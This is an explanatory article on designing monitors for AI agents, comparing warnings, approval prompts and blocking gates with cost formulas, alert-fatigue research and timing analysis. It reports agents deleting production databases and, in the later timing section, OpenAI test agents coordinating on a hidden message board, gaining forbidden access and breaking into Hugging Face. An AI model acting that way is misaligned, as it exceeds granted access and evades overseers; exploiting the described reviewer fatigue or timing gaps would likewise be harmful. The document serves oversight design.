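# Advisory AI Monitors and Blocking Gates: Choosing Between Warning and Stopping

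## What a monitor can do when it finds a problem

An AI monitor is a program that inspects what another AI system produces or is about to do, and judges whether it is harmful, mistaken or outside the system's instructions. The monitor may be a short list of forbidden commands, a statistical classifier, or a second language model that reads the first one's work. Monitors matter more now that language models work as agents, connected by software to tools so that their output runs commands, edits files or moves money. When an advisory monitor finds a problem, it alerts a person, who decides how to respond. A monitor can also serve as a blocking gate, which checks each action before it takes effect and can block it without human approval.

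Hospitals face the same choice with prescribing software, which can warn a doctor about a dangerous dose or reject the order. In writing about AI agents, the usual word for such a check is "guardrail", which covers both warning and blocking. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses it for a monitor that checks an agent's proposed action before it runs and then stops it, changes it or escalates it for a decision. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, lists allowing, denying, delaying, escalating and reshaping, and elsewhere includes a control that only logs. An agent that a vendor says "has guardrails" may therefore have no check that can stop it.

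### Eight responses to one deletion

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to tidy its database. The agent mistakes a table of customer orders for leftover test data and prepares a command to delete it. A monitor reads the command and flags it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a real accident of this kind, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

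The mildest response is a log entry. If a command is about to delete a database's orders table, for example, the monitor writes a line to a file but doesn't stop the deletion, and an engineer may read the line the next morning. The log helps with the investigation, and a few weeks of entries show how often the monitor is right before anyone relies on it.

A side note shows the same finding at the edge of the supervisor's screen while the agent keeps working. Hospital researchers call this a passive alert. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an icon or flag that users must seek out, and contrasts it with the interruptive alert, which breaks into the clinician's work. The supervisor has to dismiss an interruptive alert before doing anything else.

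Interruptive alerts that work in hospitals can fail with AI agents. The doctor who reads the alert is also the person placing the order, so interrupting the doctor holds up the order. An agent runs in a separate process, so an alert can freeze the supervisor's screen while the agent deletes a database table. Unless the designer makes the alert hold the agent's command, it is only a more noticeable warning.

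A soft stop pauses an action, such as a deletion, until the supervisor has read the monitor's objection. The supervisor can then override it, sometimes after giving a reason. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes a medical version in which a physician who orders a scan outside the guidelines may continue but has to explain why.

An approval prompt also holds the deletion until a person allows or refuses it. It differs from a soft stop mainly in what triggers it. A soft stop follows a finding and presents reasons against the action, whereas an approval prompt may appear for every command that writes to the database, suspicious or not, and only requests a decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some agent toolkits let the person edit the action as well as approve or reject it.

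The remaining responses take the decision away from the supervisor. In deny-and-continue, the gate blocks the deletion, tells the agent why and lets it try another way. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes such a guardrail. The guardrail labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Actions labeled unrelated or unsafe do not run; the agent receives a brief explanation and proposes a new action from the same state. In the deletion example, the agent might learn that the table contains orders from this morning and look for the real test data.

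*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a variant in which the gate substitutes its own weaker action for the proposed one. Instead of running a destructive command, the system can record the proposal in an audit table or compute what the command would change. For a table deletion, the paper suggests a log entry plus an offline backup.

A hard stop blocks the deletion, and the supervisor cannot override it alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a prescriber who must take significant further action, such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist, before going on. For the orders table, the equivalent would be getting consent from the engineer who owns the database. The medical literature uses the term inconsistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that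 requires a response before the prescriber can continue, and a soft stop as one that the prescriber can close without deciding anything. Many hard stops under that definition would count as soft stops elsewhere, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing override figures.

Finally, the monitor can halt the whole task, which makes sense when the deletion is a sign of a larger problem. If an attacker has planted instructions in a file that the agent read, refusing one command leaves the agent free to try the next. Halting leaves the work unfinished, and possibly leaves a database stuck halfway between two designs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the human observer of a fully autonomous agent an emergency off switch, and lists as an open question what happens after someone uses it.

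All eight responses assume that the agent has permission to delete the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes a deletion by the coding agent Replit in July 2025 to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. Removing that access would have protected the data without a monitor.

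### Whether the action waits, and who decides

The choice between advisory and blocking combines two independent questions: whether the action waits for the check, and who decides what happens to the action.

| Response | Does the deletion wait? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Log | No | Nobody, at the time |
| Side note | No | The supervisor, if quick enough |
| Interruptive alert | Only if the designer links it to the command | The supervisor |
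| Soft stop | Yes | The supervisor, against the monitor's objection |
| Approval prompt | Yes | The supervisor |
| Deny-and-continue | Yes, and it does not run | The gate; the agent chooses what to try next |
| Hard stop | Yes | The gate, unless a second person lifts the refusal |
| Halt of the task | Only if the check came first | The monitor, until someone restarts the task |

The approval prompt is the response people most often misclassify. Like a warning, it protects only if a person pays attention, but people mistake it for a gate because it makes the action wait. A supervisor who automatically clicks "allow" on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon can let a harmful action through, just like one who misses a warning in the corner of the screen.

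Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that requests for human approval can fail if they come too often, use language too technical for the reader, or arrive after the meaningful decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. It also warns that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval request through steps that each look innocent, and the reviewer sees only the last one.

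Still, a prompt does more than a warning because it holds the action until someone answers. If an agent tries to delete a database table while the supervisor is at lunch, an unanswered prompt delays the deletion by an hour, whereas an unread side note lets it go ahead. Holding the action therefore helps a good deal even when supervisors are often inattentive, but much less when they approve every prompt.

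In the opposite combination, a machine decides but the action does not wait. Synchronous monitoring checks an action before it takes effect. Asynchronous monitoring checks while the action runs or afterwards, and the monitor can end the task on its own authority. Even with that authority, an asynchronous monitor that needs ten seconds to decide would have been one second too late to save the database in Mallett's report.

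### Stages and levels of automation

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has standard terms for dividing a task between the two. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can automate each stage to a different degree. Every monitor in the example automates the first two stages by reading and judging the command. A monitor that recommends cancelling the deletion in a side note also automates part of the third stage, and a gate that refuses the deletion takes over the third and fourth.

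Their model also grades automation on a ten-level scale. A design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), lists ten such levels in plain words. Numbered from the bottom, they run as follows:

1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It executes an action if the user approves.
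6. It allows the user a limited time to veto before it executes.
7. It executes, then informs the user.
8. It executes, and informs the user only on request.
9. It executes, and informs the user only if it judges that necessary.
10. It acts without human intervention.

If the deletion is the task being automated, a log entry puts the arrangement at level 8, because the agent acts and anyone who asks can find out. A side note puts it at level 7, or at level 6 if the note appears early enough for the supervisor to cancel. The same levels apply to an interruptive alert without a link to the command. The soft stop and the approval prompt are both at level 5, because the deletion runs only with a person's consent.

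This way of counting does not work for refusals, because the deletion never runs. The level has to be assigned to the monitor's own act, the refusal. A hard stop or a halt is at level 7, because the monitor acts and then informs the supervisor. Deny-and-continue is at level 8 if the refusals are logged, level 9 if the gate reports only those it rates as serious, and level 10 if nobody learns of them.

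The scale fits awkwardly because it is meant for one machine and one person, and this case has two machines. The FAA advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. That could be a reason not to let the agent delete tables unsupervised, or a reason not to let the monitor block the deletion. In the database case, the advice should apply to the agent, because wrongly refusing a deletion causes a delay, while wrongly permitting one may destroy the data. The choice is harder in a hospital, where wrongly refusing a drug can also injure the patient.

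Designers of agent software often use a shorter ladder. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, has four rungs: proceed without notice, proceed and log, wait for approval, and block unconditionally. Such ladders describe an arrangement well but are much less useful for predicting how people will behave in it. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning largely accept the criticism that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. For example, someone who knows that a prompt is at level 5 still can't tell how carefully the supervisor will read it.

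### Terms for errors and attention

Four numbers describe how well a monitor separates harmful actions from harmless ones. If the company's agents take 1,000 actions in a week and 20 of them are harmful, the base rate, or the share of actions that are harmful, is 2%. If the monitor flags 15 of those 20, its recall is 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is 5%. The supervisor now has 64 flags, of which 15 are right, so the precision is about 23%.

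A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions. Because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, these false alarms can make up far more than 5% of all flags, which people new to these figures tend not to expect. The FAA standard states that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system can produce alarms that are mostly false, and it recommends telling users so.

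The heed rate is the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the supervisor then stops. If the supervisor stops 12 of the 15 correctly flagged harmful actions, the heed rate is 80%, and 8 of the week's 20 harmful actions get through. A gate acting on the same flags would stop all 15, but it would also stop the 49 harmless actions that were flagged. Choosing between these outcomes requires estimating how bad it is to let a harmful action through and how bad it is to stop a harmless one.

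An override is a person's decision to proceed despite an alert. If the supervisor knows that the orders table is a duplicate and lets the deletion run, the override is correct. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since the cause may be a duplicate message or a known exception. A high override rate may mean that the alerts are poor.

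Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts as they accumulate, especially when most are irrelevant. One junior doctor described the routine to Newton and colleagues: "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel". The same problem with approval prompts is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as users no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

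Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The FAA standard distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of omission, the monitor misses the deletion and the supervisor, seeing no flag, assumes nothing is wrong. In an error of commission, the monitor flags a harmless deletion and the supervisor cancels it without looking at the table.

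Complacency means checking less because the automation is usually right. For example, a supervisor who has seen 200 sound verdicts in a row might stop opening the commands at all. Irrelevant alerts contribute to alert fatigue, but complacency grows under nearly the opposite conditions, so a team that improves its monitor may fix alert fatigue and cause complacency.

### The order of the decisions

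A designer choosing a response should first consider how many flags each person will receive in a day. A supervisor who can properly investigate five flags cannot do the same for five hundred, however well the interface is designed. The designer should then consider how quickly the harm occurs. If it is complete nine seconds after a command starts, a warning can help only if the system pauses the command until someone responds.

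The third estimate is how people will respond, and a realistic one is based on a supervisor in the third month of the job, not the first week. It makes sense to choose the monitor's response only after making all three estimates, and the choice can vary by action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) outlines one arrangement, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person sees the rest.

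Testing comes next and has to cover the person as well as the monitor. Koch recommends that an organisation measure a runtime control's precision and recall, the harmless actions it wrongly blocks, the delay it adds and the review work it creates. For an advisory monitor, the organisation should also measure the heed rate, because a flag that nobody acts on doesn't prevent the orders table from being deleted.

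## Estimating the number of alerts and when blocking costs less

How many flags a monitor raises depends on three of the rates defined above: the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Call them p, r and f. True flags make up p·r of all actions. Harmless actions make up 1 − p of the total, so false flags make up (1 − p)f. The precision is therefore:

precision = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)f]

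Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check in its coding agent. The monitor flags 83 of the 100 harmful actions and 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 4,000. Only about 2% of the roughly 4,100 flagged actions are therefore harmful.

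The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. If one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the same monitor would raise 8,300 true flags and 3,960 false ones, and its precision would be 68%. A team can rarely change the base rate, and better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would have a precision of 2.4%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would raise precision to 17%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for hackers and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

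Nobody knows the base rate exactly before launch, but a team can forecast the workload without it. If only 10 of the million actions were harmful, the monitor would raise about 4,008 flags instead of 4,083. A trial on ordinary traffic with no harmful actions would therefore give nearly the right number of flags.

### Comparing the expected losses

Blocking may still be worthwhile at a precision of 2%. Although 98% of the blocked actions would be harmless, ignoring the flags would let the harmful 2% through. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

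To compare the two arrangements, a designer needs six more quantities:

- L is the loss from a harmful action that goes through.
- B is the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless action.
- A is the cost of the attention that a person gives to one flag.
- h is the heed rate.
- g is the chance that the person wrongly stops a flagged harmless action.
- u is the chance that the person catches a harmful action that the monitor missed.

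Every action falls into one of four groups. The table gives the expected cost of an action in each group when the monitor advises a person and when it acts as a gate with no person watching.

| Action | Share of all actions | Cost with advice | Cost with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | p·r | (1 − h)L + A | 0 |
| Harmful, missed | p(1 − r) | (1 − u)L | L |
| Harmless, flagged | (1 − p)f | gB + A | B |
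| Harmless, not flagged | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its share and adding up the columns gives the expected loss per action. After cancelling what the two columns have in common, blocking costs less when

p·r(1 − h)L + [p·r + (1 − p)f]A > (1 − p)f(1 − g)B + p(1 − r)u·L

The left side is what the company saves by switching from advice to a gate. Its first term is the harm that the monitor flags but the person lets through, and its second is the attention spent on all flags, true and false. The right side is what the company loses by switching. Its first term covers the harmless actions that the gate stops but a person would have allowed, which is why it contains 1 − g. The last term is the harm that the monitor misses but an attentive person would have caught.

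Setting A, g and u to zero leaves a simple condition on the ratio of the two losses:

L/B > (1 − p)f / [p·r(1 − h)]

Paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If people heeded correct flags at that rate, they would let through about 72 of the 83 harmful actions that the monitor flags. A gate would stop those 72 but also 4,000 harmless actions, or about 56 for each harmful one. Blocking therefore does less harm overall if a harmful action is more than about 56 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If people heeded 80% of the correct flags, the gate would prevent only about 17 more harmful actions than warnings would, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 241.

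These inputs are illustrative, since the base rate is invented and the other rates come from different sets of actions and different people. A team should put its own numbers into the formula and check whether the conclusion still holds when they are two or three times higher or lower.

Losing the only copy of an orders table may be tens of thousands of times as bad as making an agent retry, which favors blocking at either heed rate. A clumsy comment on an internal ticket might be ten times as bad as a retry, which favors advice. In a hospital, where a wrongful refusal can also injure the patient, L/B may be close to 1.

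B depends on both the action and what happens after the refusal. Anthropic says that a false positive in its system, which uses deny-and-continue, usually leads to a single retry. If the gate halted the whole task instead, a false positive could waste an afternoon's work. The same monitor might therefore justify deny-and-continue but not a halt.

#### Attention and human mistakes

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives rough values for the terms set to zero above. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

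At that pace, 4,083 flags would take about nine hours. That is little time if it prevents a disaster, but a lot compared with 4,000 automatic retries. If looking at a flag costs as much as a wrongful stop, and u is still zero, blocking costs less however small L is, because looking at 4,083 flags already costs more than 4,000 wrongful stops. Checking a database command probably takes longer than eight seconds, so looking at a flag may quite often cost as much as a wrongful stop when the agent can recover by itself.

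In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People stopped 54% of those seven. They also completed 97% of the actions that the task required. Eight of the eleven required actions ran without a prompt, so all the refusals were among the other three, which implies a g of about 11%. With these values for h and g, the break-even ratio in the million-action example is about 93. The values carry over only loosely to that example, because 70% of the prompts in Yan's group concerned real overreach, compared with 2% of the flags in the example, and most of the overreach was mild.

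The u term favors advice. Suppose a careful engineer who follows the agent's work stops 90% of the flagged harm and notices half of the harm that the monitor missed. Replacing the engineer with a gate would prevent about 8.3 more harmful actions among the flagged ones but miss 8.5 that the engineer would have caught among the rest. Raising L can't make the gate the better choice in this case, because the engineer stops slightly more harm. High stakes alone therefore don't justify replacing a person with a gate. The u term disappears if the engineer keeps watching after the gate goes in, and it is close to zero if the engineer sees only flagged actions.

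A person who cannot tell true flags from false ones adds nothing to a fixed rule. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, gives the rule for someone who has only the flag to go on. In the terms used here, that person should stop a flagged action if precision times L exceeds (1 − precision) times B. In the example, this means stopping every flagged action when L/B is above about 48 and none when it is below. A fixed rule would make the same decisions without taking up the person's time. Advice is worth that time when the person can look at something that separates true flags from false ones, such as the rows in the table that the agent wants to delete.

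### How many flags a person can review

The formula treats the heed rate as fixed, but nobody can keep up a high heed rate with unlimited flags. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items that need review, multiplied by the time each one takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available.

The 4,083 flags average about 204 a day over 20 working days, and four of those are right. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes 17 hours a day. One engineer with six hours for reviewing can check 72, or 35%. If the unchecked actions go ahead, an engineer who stops 80% of the harmful actions they check stops only 28% of all the harmful actions flagged. This lowers the break-even ratio for blocking from 241 to about 67, even though the engineer's skill and care haven't changed. If the unchecked actions wait instead, the queue grows by about 132 a day.

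The engineer is more likely to hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that review becomes more lenient and less reliable when there is less time per item. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds it, the operator has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Having reviewers check more alerts can reduce false alarms but also cause a team to miss more attacks, because even tireless reviewers make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team in which a simulated analyst, who is 90% accurate and never gets tired, checks some of the alerts. When the analyst can check only 12% of them, the team detects 97.1% of attacks and acts on a false alarm in 12.6% of harmless cases. When the analyst checks every alert, the false-alarm figure falls to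 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5% because the analyst dismisses some real attacks that the software flagged.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) also accounts for reviewer fatigue. Turan labeled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, mostly hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the others went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until reaching a set capacity. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

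A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 60% by the 45th review and 20% by the 65th. If the system escalates all 125 actions, nearly half reach the reviewer at that 20% level. In Turan's simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions then got through. Escalating only 80 actions (64%) lowered that to 42%, the best result at this capacity, even though nobody reviewed the other 45. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% at full escalation.

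Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. The advantage of escalating less depends on that assumption, because a reviewer who never tired would catch everything by reviewing everything. The 64% is also not a setting to copy, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above. The labels are disputable too. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately.

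In the study that produced the 13.6% figure, Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's curve also declines, but the testers started below the minimum that Turan set for an exhausted reviewer. Because their blocking rate had so little room to fall, fatigue barely affects the choice between advice and blocking, moving the break-even ratio in the example from 58 to 51. A fall from 80% to 40% would move it from 241 to 80, so fatigue matters most to teams whose reviewers start out careful.

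Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). They trained a system to decide whether to classify each image itself or hand it to an expert, considering how many the expert had already done. Their expert is also simulated, but improves during a short warm-up before tiring, and starts every session fresh. When the same share of images went to the expert, their system was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. The result supports tracking each reviewer's load if real reviewers tire in roughly this way.

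The shape of the curve matters for finer choices. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares rules for when an agent must ask for approval, using simulated sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the rules changed with how strong this fatigue effect was assumed to be. The paper concludes that cutting prompts helps only if the important ones remain. Research on AI control protocols, which aim to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm, likewise reserves a small number of human audits for the most suspicious actions.

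### Setting the threshold for a person and an alarm together

A team can also change the number of flags by moving the monitor's threshold, the score above which it flags an action. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, represents the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless actions and one for harmful ones. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, measures how well the monitor tells the two apart. Moving the threshold doesn't change that distance, so fewer false alarms mean more missed harmful actions.

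A recall of 83% with a false-positive rate of 0.4% corresponds to a distance of about 3.6. A monitor with that ability could produce any of these results on the million actions, in round numbers:

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| As in the example | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Loose | 97 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

For a gate, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one prevents 38 more harmful actions and wrongly stops 3,900 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if L is more than about 103 times B. For an advisory monitor, the same change can make things worse however large L is. Suppose an engineer heeds 80% of the correct flags when 145 flags arrive in a month, but only 13.6% when 4,083 arrive. The engineer then stops 36 harmful actions with the strict threshold and 11 with the middle one. A team that turns an advisory monitor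 into a gate, or the reverse, should therefore reconsider the threshold.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this problem for cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm alerts an operator who then examines the evidence. They treated the operator and the alarm as two noisy detectors whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the operator and the alarm together, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator responds. They concluded that setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload could bring large gains.

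For rare harms, this usually means a stricter threshold. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent. Wickens and Colcombe add that this is harder to achieve when the base rate is low.

Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments gave partly contrary results. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while watching a traffic display, with an alarm that was right about three-quarters of the time. False alerts were as common as misses in one experiment and four times as common in the other. When false alerts were more common, the pilots complied with the alarm less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe had expected some benefit of this kind because an alarm that rarely misses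 anything lets pilots attend to other work while it is silent.

But about half of the approaching aircraft in these experiments were on a conflict course, and even the alarm with more false alerts was right 72% of the time it sounded. The results are a reason to accept some false alerts, but they give little support for loosening a monitor whose flags are right 2% of the time.

How much the person's errors overlap with the alarm's also matters. Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch for abnormal states alongside an alarm and varied how much information the two shared. The more information they shared, the worse the pair performed. An engineer who sees only the command the monitor read is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, while one who can also open the table has a partly independent check.

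Signal detection models still predict such results well. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used one to compare giving people an AI system's advice with collecting their judgments independently and combining them with the system's. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted which method would be more accurate.

Some products let the supervisor adjust the threshold. To test how well people do this, Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alarm in a simulated quality inspection. All the students knew how common faults were and what each kind of mistake would cost, yet no group chose the best settings. The students who could also see how often the alarm would be right when it signaled a fault, and when it did not signal one, came closest. A settings screen for the monitor in the example should therefore show the 31%, 2% and 0.2% beside the three thresholds.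 Recall and the false-positive rate are not enough, because neither depends on how rare harmful actions are.

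## How quickly the monitor must act

A person who reaches the right decision too late does not raise the heed rate. A warning can prevent harm only if

detection time + human response time < time until the harm is irreversible

Detection time runs from the start of the action to the alert. Human response time runs from the alert until the action stops, and includes noticing the alert, understanding it, deciding what to do, and getting the stop command through. A gate or an approval prompt doesn't have to catch the action in time, because the action waits for it, but it also delays harmless work.

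The average response time is a poor guide to how often an engineer will act in time. If an engineer answers half of all alerts within a minute and the other half after more than an hour, because of meetings and sleep, the average is over 30 minutes. When the harm becomes irreversible after ten minutes, that engineer is still in time for half the alerts. If they make the right decision on 80% of the correct flags they answer in time, the heed rate is 40%.

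### Four harms with different time limits

The database deletion in Mallett's report took nine seconds. If a monitor needs five seconds to reach a verdict, the supervisor has four left to respond. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, even with the prompt already in front of them. The heed rate for such a deletion is therefore close to zero however careful the supervisor is, and blocking is worthwhile once a harmful action is about 48 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If the company can restore the table from a backup, it permanently loses only the orders placed since the last copy, and it can recover the rest for as long as it keeps the backup.

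A warning that comes too late to stop an agent from leaking a secret may still prevent the damage. If an agent puts an access key on a public page, the key leaks immediately, and deleting the page does not delete any copies people have made. But the key does damage only when someone uses it, and the owner can revoke it before then.

The owner of a leaked credential may not have long to revoke it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent gathered 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and confirmed that they worked. The next day, agents used that access to run commands on the company's servers. Other secrets, such as a patient's medical record, can't be revoked at all, so only a check before publication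 helps.

There is usually enough time to correct a wrong prescription after a warning. A doctor who enters ten times the intended dose is looking at the screen when the alert appears and can respond in seconds. The drug may not reach the patient for an hour, and a pharmacist or nurse may see the order first. If the warning fails, it is probably because the doctor dismissed it. A hard stop, by contrast, may delay a treatment that the patient needs.

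A monitor has the most time to act when an intrusion is slow. OpenAI's agents left their first note on an improvised message board on May 12 and gained forbidden internet access on May 26, more than six weeks before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know that the message board existed. Although the company had weeks to respond, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

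METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack as a "multi-day hack", but some decisions took minutes. One agent held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A person who answers alerts within half an hour would have had time to limit the intrusion as a whole, but probably not to prevent that step.

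### Warning and braking in cars

Cars allow a fairly direct comparison between warning and acting when only seconds remain. Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is closing in on the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not.

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US insurers, published a study of police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars of the same models without it, and cars with both the warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. The difference was larger for crashes with injuries, where the reductions were 20% and 56%. Volvos that braked automatically at low speeds without first warning the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 43% less often than similar cars from other makers.

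The gap between 27% and 50% is only a rough estimate of what braking adds. The warning-only cars and the braking cars were largely different models, so their sensors and alerts may have differed too. Both systems were optional, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, although Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk. Cars with both systems were also rear-ended 20% more often, and abrupt stops are one possible reason.

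Results for heavy trucks were different. Eric Teoh, of the same institute, later found that trucks with the warning alone had 44% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than trucks with neither system, while trucks with automatic braking had 41% fewer. The haulage companies that chose each system may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that trained professionals can sometimes benefit as much from a warning as from automatic action. However, any driver is already watching the road with a foot near the brake, while someone supervising an AI agent may be reading email when the warning arrives.

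### Making the check faster

If people cannot respond in time, the action has to wait for a check, and a slow check slows the agent. A large language model used as the monitor has to read the agent's work separately, which can take seconds and use nearly as much computation as running the agent itself.

An activation probe avoids most of that work. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs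 about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Probes can look for misbehavior by an agent as well as misuse by its user. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task.

#### Checking text as it appears

A monitor can also start checking before the model finishes its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, pairs a classifier that checks the user's request with one that checks the model's answer as it streams. Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with a single "exchange classifier", which first checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request in batches of tokens. If it detects harm partway through the answer, the system can withhold the rest.

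Repeated checking creates more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor checked each answer 100 times, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly interrupt about 9.5% of harmless answers. Checks on neighboring words are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but one stray high score can still end a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, which means a flag requires a run of suspicious text.

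A harmless answer and a harmful one may share an opening paragraph. If the training data labels whole answers, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% score on that paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score the shared opening as harmless without a penalty and raise its score when the harmful part arrived.

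Monitoring output as it streams suits agents particularly well because an unfinished command has no effect. If an agent spends 20 seconds reasoning about a deletion and writing the command, a monitor that reads along as the agent writes can reach a verdict at about the moment the command is complete. With a chatbot, the user has already read whatever appeared before the monitor interrupted.

#### Using a slow check only where it is needed

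A cascade runs a fast check on everything and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first check finds suspicious. If the fast check takes t₁ seconds, the slow one takes t₂, and the first stage sends on a share q of actions, then:

mean delay = t₁ + q·t₂

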